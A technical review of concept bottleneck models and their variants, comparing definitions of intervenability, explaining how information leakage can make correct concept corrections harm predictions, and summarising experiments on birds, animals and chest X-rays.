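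Huang and colleagues link this responsiveness to "concept integrity", a score that is high when the filters in a group respond to the same concept and the filters for each concept are concentrated in one group. The link looks weak, because on celebrity faces the plain CBM had the lowest integrity score of the three (0.34, against 0.37 for the CEM and 0.40 for their model), yet true values helped it at least as much as they helped their model. A simpler explanation is that the label predictors in the plain CBM and in their model both receive a single number per concept, while a CEM's vectors carry information about the image even when the value entered is false. Huang and colleagues trained each model only once and claim only an association.

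A small loss from false values is desirable for some purposes but not others. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues counted it as an advantage in their earlier tests of CEMs, because real users make mistakes. But Huang and colleagues treat it as a sign that the model may be bypassing its concepts.

A large loss isn't always a good sign either. Park and colleagues trained CBMs on data in which they had flipped each concept label with a fixed probability, to imitate careless annotation. They then corrected the concepts of the bird model at test time:

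| Concept labels flipped in training | Accuracy without corrections | Accuracy with every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

A model trained with 40% of labels flipped was less accurate with every concept corrected than the cleanly trained model was with none corrected. Park and colleagues had trained the label predictor on the flipped labels too, so it had learned the wrong weights, which corrections don't change. For one species of sparrow, useful concepts such as a grey back lost most of their influence on the prediction.

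They also entered false values for randomly chosen concepts. A few false values barely affected the cleanly trained models but did considerably more damage to those trained on noisy labels. The bird model trained with 20% noise gained 45 points from true values, compared with about 26 for the cleanly trained one, and was also more sensitive to false values. It would seem to rely on its concepts well by Huang and colleagues' test, although it was the worse model. The test can show that the answer depends on the concept values, but not that the label predictor weighs them properly.

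With noisy labels, about 23% of concepts lost more accuracy than average, and for 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts were all in this group. The model's predictions also tended to be more uncertain for the worst affected concepts, so correcting the most uncertain concepts first worked well. At 20% noise, correcting the five most uncertain concepts raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 71.2%, while correcting five random ones raised it to 56.2%. At 40% noise, even correcting the ten most uncertain concepts raised it to only 10.7%.

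## Definitions of intervenability

Researchers use at least four definitions of intervenability, and which model counts as more intervenable can depend on the definition. Park and colleagues' bird models trained on noisy labels gained more accuracy from corrections than the one trained on clean labels, so they are more intervenable by that measure, although they were less accurate both before and after the corrections.

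### The average fall in loss

Laguna and colleagues define intervenability as the average fall in a model's loss when someone edits its concepts:

E[L(g(ĉ), y) − L(g(c′), y)]

Here L is the task loss, y is the right answer, ĉ is the list of predicted concept values and c′ is the list after the edit. The average covers all cases in the data and, for each case, all edits a user might make, weighted by a probability distribution π.

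π describes the user's behaviour: which concepts they edit and what values they enter. In the simplest version, the user picks a fixed number of concepts at random and enters their true values. In another, the user tends to pick uncertain concepts, with a chance proportional to 1/(|ĉᵢ − 0.5| + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. π can depend on anything about the case, even the right answer, so it can also describe ideal strategies that no real user could follow. When real people do the intervening, their edits replace the samples from π.

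A model therefore has a different intervenability for each π, and changing π can change which of two models scores higher. Suppose a true value lowers one model's loss by 0.4 and a false value raises it by 0.8, while a second model's loss falls by 0.3 and rises by 0.2. The first model scores higher when users are right 90% of the time (0.28 against 0.25), but lower when they are right 80% of the time (0.16 against 0.20). Such a pair of models is plausible, because Huang and colleagues found that models that gained more from true values also lost more from false ones.

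For an ordinary network, the formula becomes E[L(g(z), y) − L(g(z′), y)], where z is the original activations and z′ is the result of editing them through a probe to match c′. The score then depends on the probe, the distance and λ as well as on the network, so a poor probe can produce a low score even if the network uses the concepts.

Here are four cases with made-up losses. The last two columns show the probability that the model assigned to the right answer, which is e⁻ᴸ if the loss L is cross-entropy.

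| Case | Loss before | Loss after | Fall in loss | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 41% | 82% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 49.7% | 74% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 55% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 82% | 49.7% |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 57% | 68% |

The intervenability is 0.2, but the correction harms case 4. If the task is a yes-or-no question, the model gets this case right before the correction and wrong after it. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) averages the rises and falls in loss separately, so that such harm is visible. In this example, the falls average 0.325 and the rises 0.125, and the intervenability is the difference, 0.2.

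### The advantage of a bad start

A model can also score higher because its uncorrected predictions are worse. We can compare the model above, A, with a model B whose losses on the same four cases are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 before correction, and 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 after it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss before | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average loss after | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Intervenability | 0.2 | 0.3 |
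| Average of the falls | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Average of the rises | 0.125 | 0.025 |

B is worse than A both before and after correction, yet its intervenability is higher. Corrections also seem to harm B less, partly because its prediction for case 4 was already poor and had less room to get worse.

Lai and colleagues give a formula that separates out the effect of the starting point. If the loss is cross-entropy and the user enters true values for a set of concepts S, the intervenability equals

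I(Y; C_S | X) + K₀ − K₁

The first term is the information that the true concept values add about the answer once the input is known. It is the same for every model. K₀ is how far the model's uncorrected predictions are, on average, from the best possible predictions given the input. K₁ is how far its corrected predictions are, on average, from the best possible predictions given the input and the corrected concepts. Making the uncorrected predictions worse raises K₀ and therefore the score.

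The formula also implies that an excellent model can score zero. If a photo already shows every concept clearly, the first term is zero, and if the model also makes perfect use of the photo, K₀ is zero too, because corrections have nothing to improve. Laguna and colleagues accept that a network doesn't always need to be intervenable, and add that it shouldn't be expected to respond to concepts that don't predict the answer. Almudévar and colleagues found that corrections changed little on two image datasets, MPI3D and Shapes3D, where the concepts were weak predictors of the answer. A low score alone therefore doesn't show that the label predictor is at fault.

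One remedy is to measure every model against the same baseline. Skirzyński and colleagues compute the accuracy version of Laguna and colleagues' measure (accuracy after intervention minus accuracy before), but for models that support an expert's decisions, they subtract the accuracy of a fixed baseline instead. In their robot task, correcting every concept raised a CBM's accuracy by 7.5 points, to only 4 points above an ordinary network's. If the CBM had started with lower accuracy and reached the same final accuracy, its gain would have been larger, but its margin over the ordinary network would not have changed.

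### Improvement with every correction

An average can also hide corrections that do harm in one order and not in another. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describe intervenability as a steady increase in accuracy as the user corrects more concepts, a reading they attribute to Vandenhirtz and colleagues. They turn it into a condition on R(S), the expected loss after a user sets the concepts in S to their true values. For every set S and every further concept i,

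R(S ∪ {i}) − R(S) ≤ 0

If this holds, a user can correct concepts in any order and stop at any time without having raised the expected loss.

A model that grades knees might have these expected losses:

| Concepts corrected | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| Spur | 0.7 |
| Narrowing | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.2 |

Correcting both concepts lowers the loss by 0.4, and correcting one at random lowers it by 0.05 on average, so the model's intervenability is positive under Laguna and colleagues' definition. The model does not meet the stricter condition because correcting only the spur raises the loss.

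The usual plot of performance against the number of corrections wouldn't show this failure, because it averages over which concepts are corrected. The average losses would fall at every step, from 0.6 to 0.55 to 0.2. Galliamov and colleagues report a steady rise in accuracy for their penalised models, but this is also an average, so individual orders of correction could still include harmful steps.

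Testing the condition in full is possible only for short lists of concepts. There are 80 ways to choose a set and one further concept to correct from a list of five concepts, and about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ from a list of 50. Verghese and colleagues therefore tested their models of 50 bird concepts on 512 random orders of correction. In a model trained to answer well once all the concepts are correct, 91.2% of the orders at some point raised the loss above its level with no corrections. Training with an added penalty for rises in loss reduced this to 51.4%.

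Both models fail the condition, but the rises were tiny. The largest rise averaged 0.0054 in the model without the penalty and 0.0004 in the model with it. A yes-or-no condition does not distinguish rises this small from a rise of 0.5, so the size of the largest rise is probably more useful to report than the share of orders that contain a rise.

A model can also come closer to meeting the condition by starting with a higher loss. Lai and colleagues repeated this experiment with 80 sets of concepts. For every set, the penalty reduced the largest rise, but it also increased the loss whether none, some or all of the concepts were correct. Almost all of the added loss was there before any correction.

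The condition concerns expected loss, so it permits harm in individual cases such as case 4. A condition that ruled out such harm would be too strict, because even an ideal reasoner would fail it. If most birds with black wings are crows, being correctly told that a bird has black wings should raise the predicted probability of "crow", which makes the prediction worse for the occasional black-winged bird that isn't a crow. With cross-entropy as the loss, however, true information never raises an ideal reasoner's *expected* loss.

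### At least as good as the concepts alone

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) sets a minimum accuracy that doesn't depend on how accurate the model was before the intervention. Its condition, bounded intervenability, requires that after a user corrects any set of concepts, the model be at least as accurate as a Bayes classifier given only those concepts. A Bayes classifier assigns each answer its true probability given its inputs. For instance, if an X-ray is too noisy for the model to read, a doctor who enters three findings should get an answer at least as reliable as those findings allow. The condition is meant to rule out leakage poisoning, in which information from an unusual input keeps distorting the model's predictions after the user has corrected its concepts.

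The condition must hold for any test distribution. In symbols, with p(y) as the probability that the model gives to the right answer after the correction:

E_test[p(y)] ≥ E_data[P(y | c_S)]

The left side is an average over the test cases, and the right side is an average over the real data distribution. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe this as a comparison of accuracy, but the formula compares the average probability given to the correct answer, which can lead to a different conclusion.

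Suppose 60% of the birds with black wings in a dataset are crows and 40% are ravens, and a user has corrected only the wing colour. The Bayes classifier gives "crow" a probability of 60% every time, so it always answers "crow" and is right 60% of the time. The average probability it gives to the right answer is lower, at 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A second model is always completely certain, and answers "raven" for a randomly chosen quarter of the birds and "crow" for the rest. It is right 55% of the time, so it gives the right answer an average probability of 0.55. This model satisfies the formula even though it is less accurate than the Bayes classifier, because its overconfidence raises the average probability enough to offset its extra mistakes.

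The phrase "any test distribution" also needs a limit. Suppose the photos are pure noise, so a model can use only the wing colour. If all the black-winged birds in the test set are ravens, the model can reach 60% accuracy only by answering "raven" most of the time. If they are all crows, it has to answer "crow" most of the time, and no model can do both. The condition makes more sense for changes that affect how the inputs look but not how the concepts relate to the answer.

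Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues mostly tested changes of that type, and they compared accuracy rather than probability. In the main test, they added speckled noise to photos of birds, animals, celebrities and everyday objects, then corrected random concepts. They approximated the Bayes classifier with a small network that received only the corrected concepts, and used its accuracy as the threshold. This network can't be more accurate than the true Bayes classifier on average, so the threshold was, if anything, slightly too low. Their model, MixCEM, which relies less on the image when it is unsure of a concept, stayed near or above the threshold on most tasks. The exceptions were the everyday objects and a short stretch of the curve for celebrities. None of the other models that were accurate with incomplete concept lists met the threshold as consistently.

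A model can meet this bar and still get worse with each correction. These made-up accuracies show how the first three definitions can disagree:

| Concepts corrected | Bayes classifier | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| Spur | 60% | 85% | 50% | 65% |
| Spur and narrowing | 80% | 88% | 70% | 90% |

Model 1 is always above the threshold, but a user would get better results by not intervening. Model 2 improves with both corrections but never reaches the threshold. Model 3 stays above the threshold and gains 20 points once both concepts are correct, but it loses 5 points if the user stops after correcting the spur concept.

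### Agreement with an expert

Espinosa Zarlenga proposes testing instead whether the model and an expert give the same answer when both are given the true concepts. He treats this as equivalent to asking whether accuracy rises as users correct more concepts, but the two tests can give different results. An expert who knows only that a bird has black wings would answer "crow" in the example above. A model that also uses the shape of the beak in the photo might correctly answer "raven", in which case disagreeing with the expert makes it more accurate.

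Espinosa Zarlenga argues that models with incomplete concept lists should use such extra information, but doing so counts against them under the agreement test unless the expert also sees the photo.

Corrections can also raise accuracy in a model that was never rewarded for predicting concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network on the bird task without such a reward. During training, he assigned 22 of its units to concepts, overwrote them with the true concept values, and penalised wrong answers. Corrections then improved the network's accuracy. Without an intervention, the units partly tracked their concepts, with an average AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for an independently trained CBM. The units would therefore be a less reliable guide to what a user should correct than the gain from corrections suggests.

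Another of his experiments comes closer to testing agreement. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in the CBM that has 500 unlabelled units beside its 22 concepts, and compared them with the top five from an independently trained CBM, which has no unlabelled units. On average, 4.3 of the five inputs matched, compared with 4.5 for two independently trained CBMs that differed only in their random starting weights. The average was only 2.0 when the model with unlabelled units was trained without the penalty for wrong answers given true concepts.

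So the penalty made the model use concepts much as a plain CBM does. This doesn't show that an expert would use them the same way, because the comparison used the plain CBM in place of an expert, and that model identified the right species less than half the time before corrections. Two models can also rank the same five inputs highest but weight them differently. A direct test would have experts name the species from the concepts alone, then compare their answers with the model's.

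### Training a network to respond to corrections

The first of the four definitions is the easiest to use as a training objective, because it is an average of losses that an algorithm can increase by adjusting the weights step by step. Laguna and colleagues use it to fine-tune ordinary networks before anyone intervenes on them.

Maximising intervenability alone could damage the network, since it can raise the score by making its unedited predictions worse. They therefore combine it with the ordinary task loss. Subtracting the intervenability from the loss before the edit gives

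L(before) − [L(before) − L(after)] = L(after)

The starting loss cancels out, and a bad start no longer earns anything. A more general version minimises (1 − β) L(before) + β L(after), where β sets how much the edited predictions count. The experiments use β = 1, which leaves only the loss after the edit. The procedure is:

1. Train a probe on a small set of examples with concept labels.
2. Run a batch of these examples through h to get their activations z.
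3. Choose half of the concepts at random, enter their true values, and edit z through the probe to get z′.
4. Compute g(z′) and adjust the weights of g to reduce the loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with further batches.

Only g changes, because changing h as well would shift the activations, and the probe would need retraining as they shifted. Keeping h fixed also lets other systems continue using its activations.

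On synthetic data where the concepts determined the answer, the tuned network responded to corrections about as well as a CBM. When the concept list was incomplete, it kept the ordinary network's advantage over the CBM and gained more from corrections than the untuned network did. Corrections still helped when Laguna and colleagues used only 0.5% of the labelled set (50 examples) for the probe and the tuning. On animal photos, the tuned network outperformed CBMs.

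On the bird photos, tuning made the network's predictions visibly worse when no concepts were corrected. With β = 1, every training example has half of its concepts corrected, so the objective doesn't directly measure accuracy without corrections. A lower β might help, but it would also require training h and the probe, which Laguna and colleagues leave to future work.

### Results on chest X-rays

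The most practical test used 54,276 chest X-rays from a hospital in Boston, one per patient. The network had to predict whether each X-ray showed any finding. The 13 concepts included fracture, pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. Software extracted the concepts and the answers from radiologists' reports.

Entering true concept values improved the network's predictions only after tuning, and the tuned network then surpassed the CBM. X-rays from Stanford gave similar results. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the untuned network may not have relied much on these concepts. Its failure is surprising, because knowing that a patient has pneumonia should nearly settle whether there is a finding. For the same reason, the task is an easy test for the tuned network, which had to learn a fairly simple link between the concepts and the answer.

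Tuning also improved the predictions that the network made without any intervention:

| Model | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned network | 0.789 | 0.444 |
| Tuned for intervenability | 0.808 | 0.314 |
| Tuned to predict the concepts too | 0.785 | 0.450 |
| Tuned with concepts as extra inputs | 0.773 | 0.459 |
| CBM | 0.765 | 0.427 |
| CBM built on the untuned network | 0.801 | 0.301 |

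The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, so lower is better. It improves when a model ranks patients better or when its probabilities are better calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the patients given a 70% probability of a finding have it. The gain in AUROC was small, so most of the improvement in the Brier score probably came from calibration. Laguna and colleagues' plots of predicted against actual frequencies support this. On both sets of X-rays and on the synthetic data, the tuned network was closer to perfect calibration than the untuned network and the CBM.

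They suggest that tuning makes the network less overconfident. Extra training on the labelled examples can't fully explain this, since the other two tuned networks used the same examples and their Brier scores got slightly worse.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that correcting a model's concepts will improve its predictions. The CBM built on the untuned network predicts the concepts from that network's activations, then predicts the answer from the concepts. It had the best Brier score and the second-best AUROC, but correcting its concepts helped only slightly, had no effect, or made its predictions worse.

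## Why correct interventions can make predictions worse

A user who enters only true values can still make a model's prediction worse. This can happen even when the label predictor is perfect, because a model's mistakes sometimes cancel each other.

### Mistakes that cancel out

Suppose a model compares the swelling in a patient's two knees. It predicts c₁ for the left knee and c₂ for the right, and outputs the difference, c₁ − c₂. Both knees are swollen, so the true values are (1, 1) and the correct answer is 0. Because the image is too dark, the model misses the swelling in both.

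| | c₁ | c₂ | Answer | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0 | 0 | 0 | right |
| Left knee corrected | 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong |
| Both corrected | 1 | 1 | 0 | right |

Here the label predictor uses the correct rule, and the two concepts fully determine the answer. The user has removed one of two mistakes that were offsetting each other.

Correcting one concept does harm on average only if the two errors occur together often enough. Suppose both errors have mean zero, variance σ² and correlation ρ. The expected squared error of the answer is then 2σ²(1 − ρ) before any correction and σ² after the user corrects one concept, so the correction raises the expected loss when ρ is above ½. Dark images could easily produce such a correlation. A user who always corrects both knees together avoids the problem.

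The same thing can happen between separate models. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) gives an example in which two models pass their outputs to a third. The first two make mistakes in different places, and the third uses this pattern to classify every point correctly. When an error-free version replaces one of the first two, the third model does worse, even after retraining, because the old model's mistakes carried information that the correct outputs don't.

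### Leakage between concepts and from the task

A correct concept prediction can carry extra information about the label. Suppose a dataset contains only black-winged birds, half of them crows and half ravens. The model gives "black wings" a probability of 0.95 for every crow and 0.85 for every raven. Both values correctly indicate black wings, but the label predictor has learned to answer "crow" above 0.9 and "raven" below it, so it classifies every bird correctly. If a user confirms that a raven has black wings by setting the probability to 1, the answer changes to "crow". Doing this for every bird lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%.

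This is leakage, and Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms of it using mutual information I(A; B), the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Cᵢ is the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of it, and Y is the right answer.

- **Leakage between concepts:** I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), so the representation of one concept reveals more about another concept than the true value does.
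- **Leakage from the task:** I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), so the representation reveals more about the answer than the true value does.

Every bird in the example has black wings, so the true value gives no information about the species, while the predicted value gives one bit. Ravens have heavier beaks than crows, so if "heavy beak" is another concept on the list, the predicted wing value leaks information about that too.

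*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) turns these comparisons into scores, and *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) scales them by entropy. The task score becomes

max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

The wing value gets the maximum score of 1. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead measures how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. In this example, the difference is 50 points.

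Both comparisons can miss leakage. A model that often predicts a concept incorrectly loses some information about the answer, and leaked information can offset that loss and bring the score to zero. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) avoids this by estimating I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information that the predicted concepts add about the answer once the true ones are known. But this measure can also miss leakage, because it is zero whenever the true concepts determine the answer, as they would here with "heavy beak" on the list, even if the label predictor still predicts the species from the wing value.

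A low score can also mean that a model makes little use of its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues computed the task score for four designs, each trained once. A plain CBM scored 0.052, a CEM 0.098, and ProbCBM 0.108. An energy-based model scored 0.002, because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

### Leakage poisoning

In a plain CBM, correcting a concept overwrites any information that had leaked into its value. A CEM computes both of its vectors for each concept from the image, so the leaked information remains after the correction. If the image is unfamiliar, that information can still cause the label predictor to make a mistake.

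Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) call this leakage poisoning. They compared models on clean and noisy photos. Once every concept was correct, a plain CBM was equally accurate on both, because its label predictor received the same zeros and ones in either case. A CEM remained far less accurate on the noisy photos. Its vectors for noisy photos formed a separate cluster from those for clean ones, even after all the corrections, so its label predictor received inputs unlike any from its training.

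V-CEM avoids this by inserting fixed vectors, at the price of discarding everything the image says about a corrected concept. MixCEM, the model that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose, keeps some of that information when the model seems to understand the image. It builds each concept's "present" vector from two parts:

c⁺ = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p)) r⁺(x)

The first part, c̄⁺, is the same for all inputs, while the second, r⁺(x), depends on the image x. H(p) is the entropy, in bits, of the predicted probability p that the concept is present. The "absent" vector has the same form. As in a CEM, the label predictor receives a mixture of the "present" and "absent" vectors.

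| Predicted probability p | Entropy H(p) | Share of r⁺(x) that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 53% |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 12% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0% |

If c̄⁺ is (3, 1) and r⁺(x) is (1, −2), a prediction of 0.9 gives the vector (3.53, −0.06), and a prediction of 0.5 gives (3, 1). A correction changes only how the model mixes the two vectors, so the scaling still depends on the model's uncertainty in its original prediction. If the scaling used the corrected value of 0 or 1 instead, the entropy would be zero, and the image-dependent part would return at full strength.

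Training prepares the label predictor to work without the image-dependent parts by randomly dropping some of them and by penalising wrong predictions made using only the fixed parts and the true concept values. As in a CEM, training also sets some concepts to their true values at random. After training, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues calibrate the concept probabilities to make the entropies more reliable.

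On clean images without corrections, MixCEM was close to a CEM:

| Accuracy on clean images | Plain CBM | CEM | MixCEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, full concept list | 71.0% | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| Birds, a quarter of the concepts | 56.5% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| Animals, full concept list | 87.5% | 91.1% | 89.9% |
| Animals, a tenth of the concepts | 76.3% | 90.1% | 88.7% |
| Everyday objects | 77.0% | 80.1% | 78.6% |
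| Celebrity faces | 24.2% | 34.9% | 35.6% |

The difference appeared when they corrected concepts on noisy images. With a tenth of the animal concepts corrected, MixCEM was up to about 48 points more accurate than a CEM and 41 points more accurate than IntCEM. On blurred, lower-resolution or geometrically distorted images, it also did better than the other models that can use leaked information.

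Another test used bird photos whose backgrounds matched the species in training but not at test time. When the concept list was incomplete and every listed concept was corrected, MixCEM scored more than 10 points higher than IntCEM. With the complete list and no corrections, ProbCBM did better than MixCEM.

The scaling works only if the model becomes less certain on unusual images. Its concept predictions did become less certain with noise, but a model can also make confident predictions that are wrong, which leaves the image-dependent part almost fully active. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also note that an expert can't correct a concept they can't recognise in a poor image, and that MixCEM doesn't always regain its clean-image accuracy after corrections when the concept list is incomplete.

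### Removing the extra information

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage to the concept loss, which doesn't penalise a unit for containing more than its concept. The unit for "black wings" therefore has no single correct activation. It might hold 2.9 for a crow and 1.7 for a raven, so a user who knows only the wing colour can't know which value to enter.

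Their minimal CBM penalizes I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that unit j holds about the input beyond its own concept. Under their assumptions, reducing this information amounts to reducing the squared distance between the unit's average activation and its target, which is either +3 or −3.

To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some factors off the concept list. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about those factors the model's representation removed beyond what the true concepts removed. In one dataset, MPI3D, the task is to name the shape of an object on a robot arm.

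| | Plain CBM | CEM | Minimal CBM, weak penalty | Minimal CBM, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked information, robot arm | 28.1% | 43.2% | 10.7% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy, robot arm | 99.9% | 100.0% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Leaked information, birds | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Accuracy, birds | 77.6% | 77.5% | 78.3% | 73.5% |

The leakage figures cover factors relevant to the task, but models also retained information about irrelevant ones. On another synthetic dataset, Shapes3D, a plain CBM removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, which doesn't affect the answer. Even the weak penalty reduced this figure to zero.

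The robot-arm results show that high accuracy is weak evidence that a model uses its concepts. The plain CBM was almost always right, but most of its accuracy must have come from leakage, since accuracy fell to about 25% under the strong penalty. A stochastic CBM, which doesn't pass the raw activations to its label predictor, reached a similar 24.2%.

On data with informative concepts, a plain CBM's error could rise after several corrections. Minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty responded best to corrections, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. On the animal data, where all the models had little leakage, the methods performed almost identically.

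A cruder remedy is the hard CBM, which rounds each predicted concept to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it. Galliamov and colleagues found that hard CBMs reached high accuracy once most of the concepts were correct, but their accuracy started far below that of the models with the information penalty and improved much more slowly over the first few corrections.

Almudévar and colleagues don't consider the loss of accuracy a drawback, because it shows that the model relies less on information outside its concepts. Someone who wants correct predictions may disagree, particularly if nobody can supply a complete list of concepts.

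### Leakage that survives a correction

Espinosa Zarlenga makes that objection in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). If the concepts don't determine the answer, an accurate model has to get the missing information from the input. He argues for controlling where the model stores this information, because trying to remove it all makes the model less accurate.

In the crow example, storing information about the beak in the wing unit did harm because the user overwrote that unit. If the model had stored it in a separate unit, the user could have confirmed the wing colour without erasing the information about the beak.

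He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let R be the part of the representation that a correction does not change, and C̄ᵢ the part that changes when someone corrects concept i.

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). R contains what the input says about the answer beyond the concepts.
- **Localisation:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). Given everything else in the representation, C̄ᵢ adds as much information about the answer as the true concept adds to the other true concepts. (The subscript −i means all concepts except i.)

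To encourage sufficiency, he adds an endpoint loss, which is the task loss after the software has set all the concepts to their true values. (This is the penalty that made his hybrid model with 500 unlabelled units respond well to corrections.) If the loss is cross-entropy and the label predictor makes the best possible use of its inputs, the endpoint loss equals

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

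H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so training can reduce the loss only by increasing I(Y; R | C), the left side of the sufficiency condition.

Localisation has no such derivation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that it follows from networks' tendency to learn simple solutions. If training keeps supplying the true wing colour through one unit, using that unit is simpler than encoding the colour again elsewhere. He supports this hypothesis with the ordinary network whose assigned units came to track their concepts.

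In his experiments with 22 bird concepts, leakage alone did not determine whether corrections worked. Corrections helped CEMs, ProbCBMs and hybrids with a small unlabelled path. They gave little or no benefit to large hybrids, CEMs trained without random corrections, and jointly trained CBMs that pass logits to the label predictor. Adding the endpoint loss made all three respond to corrections, and it increased a CEM's training time by about 10%. With all 112 concepts, even the unresponsive models improved after corrections, though less than an independently trained CBM did.

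Corrections can lower accuracy even when a model is trained with the endpoint loss. Espinosa Zarlenga gave models only 9 of the 85 animal attributes. A jointly trained CBM with this loss was more accurate than an independent one before any corrections, but its accuracy fell as he corrected its concepts. The joint model has no path that bypasses the concepts, so information about the missing attributes had to leak into the concept values, and each correction erased some of it.

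Espinosa Zarlenga also says that the two conditions alone don't guarantee useful corrections, since the label predictor might misuse a well-organised representation. He describes benign leakage as necessary but not sufficient for a model with incomplete concepts to be both accurate and responsive.

### A correction that changes the meaning of another value

Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga himself, proved in October 2026 that corrections can do harm when localisation is exact and sufficiency is nearly so. They define the intervention harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

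η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

where R(S) is the expected loss after the correction and R(∅) is the expected loss without one. They call it endpoint harm if S contains every concept on the list, and partial harm if it contains only some of them. A negative value means that the corrections help on average.

By the theorem, for any ε > 0 and any M, there is a case in which localisation is exact, the two sides of the sufficiency condition differ by less than ε, and the endpoint harm, in squared loss, is greater than M.

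The proof uses one known concept C and one factor U that isn't on the list. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the correct label is Y = C + bU, where b is greater than 1. The encoder gets C wrong with a small probability p. The model also has an unlabelled unit Z, which is 1 if U differs from the *predicted* concept and 0 if they are the same. The label predictor recovers U by comparing Z with the concept value it receives.

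Suppose b = 3 and both C and U are 1, so the right answer is 4. The encoder wrongly predicts 0 for the concept:

| | Concept value | Z | Recovered U | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| After correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Before the correction, the model recovers U correctly, and its answer is off by 1. The correction fixes the concept but leaves Z at 1, which still means "different from the predicted concept". Because the concept is now 1, the label predictor infers that U is 0, and the answer is off by 3.

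The expected squared loss is p before the correction and b²p after it, so the harm is (b² − 1)p. It has no upper limit because b can be as large as we like. But increasing b also stretches the scale of the answers. Here is the result for an encoder that is wrong 1% of the time:

| b | Loss before | Loss after | Harm | Harm divided by the variance of Y | Wrong answers before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
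| 3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.032 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100.00 | 99.99 | 0.040 | 1% |

The share of wrong answers doesn't change, so "arbitrarily large" refers to the size of the squared errors, not to how many answers the correction makes wrong. Relative to the variance of Y, which is (1 + b²)/4, the harm is always below 4p, so it is small when the encoder is rarely wrong.

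A change of units doesn't explain the harm under every loss, however. If we treat the four possible answers as classes and use cross-entropy, a label predictor that is optimal for the uncorrected inputs is certain about U. After the correction, it assigns zero probability to the right answer in 1% of cases, so the expected loss is infinite even though the share of wrong answers is still 1%.

The theorem doesn't cover exact sufficiency. In this construction, the sufficiency gap is the entropy of the encoder's mistakes, which is zero only if p = 0, when there is nothing to correct. If sufficiency were exact, R and the true concepts would contain as much information about the answer as the input and the true concepts do. A label predictor that used them optimally could not have a higher expected loss than the uncorrected model, but a predictor trained only on uncorrected inputs could.

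Storing U directly in Z would remove the harm in the example. Retraining only the label predictor wouldn't, because Z would still encode U relative to a prediction that the user has replaced. Since the endpoint loss favours storing U directly, the theorem is a stronger objection to using approximate sufficiency and localisation as a safety test than to training with that loss.

### Training against partial harm

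The endpoint loss covers only the state in which every concept is correct. To reduce harm along the way, Verghese and colleagues add a monotonicity loss, the average of

max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S))

where ℓ(S) is the task loss for one example after the concepts in S have their true values. The penalty applies whenever correcting one more concept, i, raises the loss. Training samples five such steps for each batch of examples. The penalty can change the label predictor and the unlabelled path but not the concept predictions. Without this restriction, training made the concept predictions less accurate.

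The first experiments tested both losses on synthetic data with five known concepts and 2 to 15 hidden ones, and checked all 120 orders in which the known concepts could be corrected. Without either loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. The endpoint loss made full correction beneficial on average, but partial harm remained. Adding the monotonicity loss reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. The monotonicity loss alone was less effective against endpoint harm. When the answer depended more on hidden concepts, endpoint harm was greater and more of the orders were harmful, although the largest partial harm did not increase.

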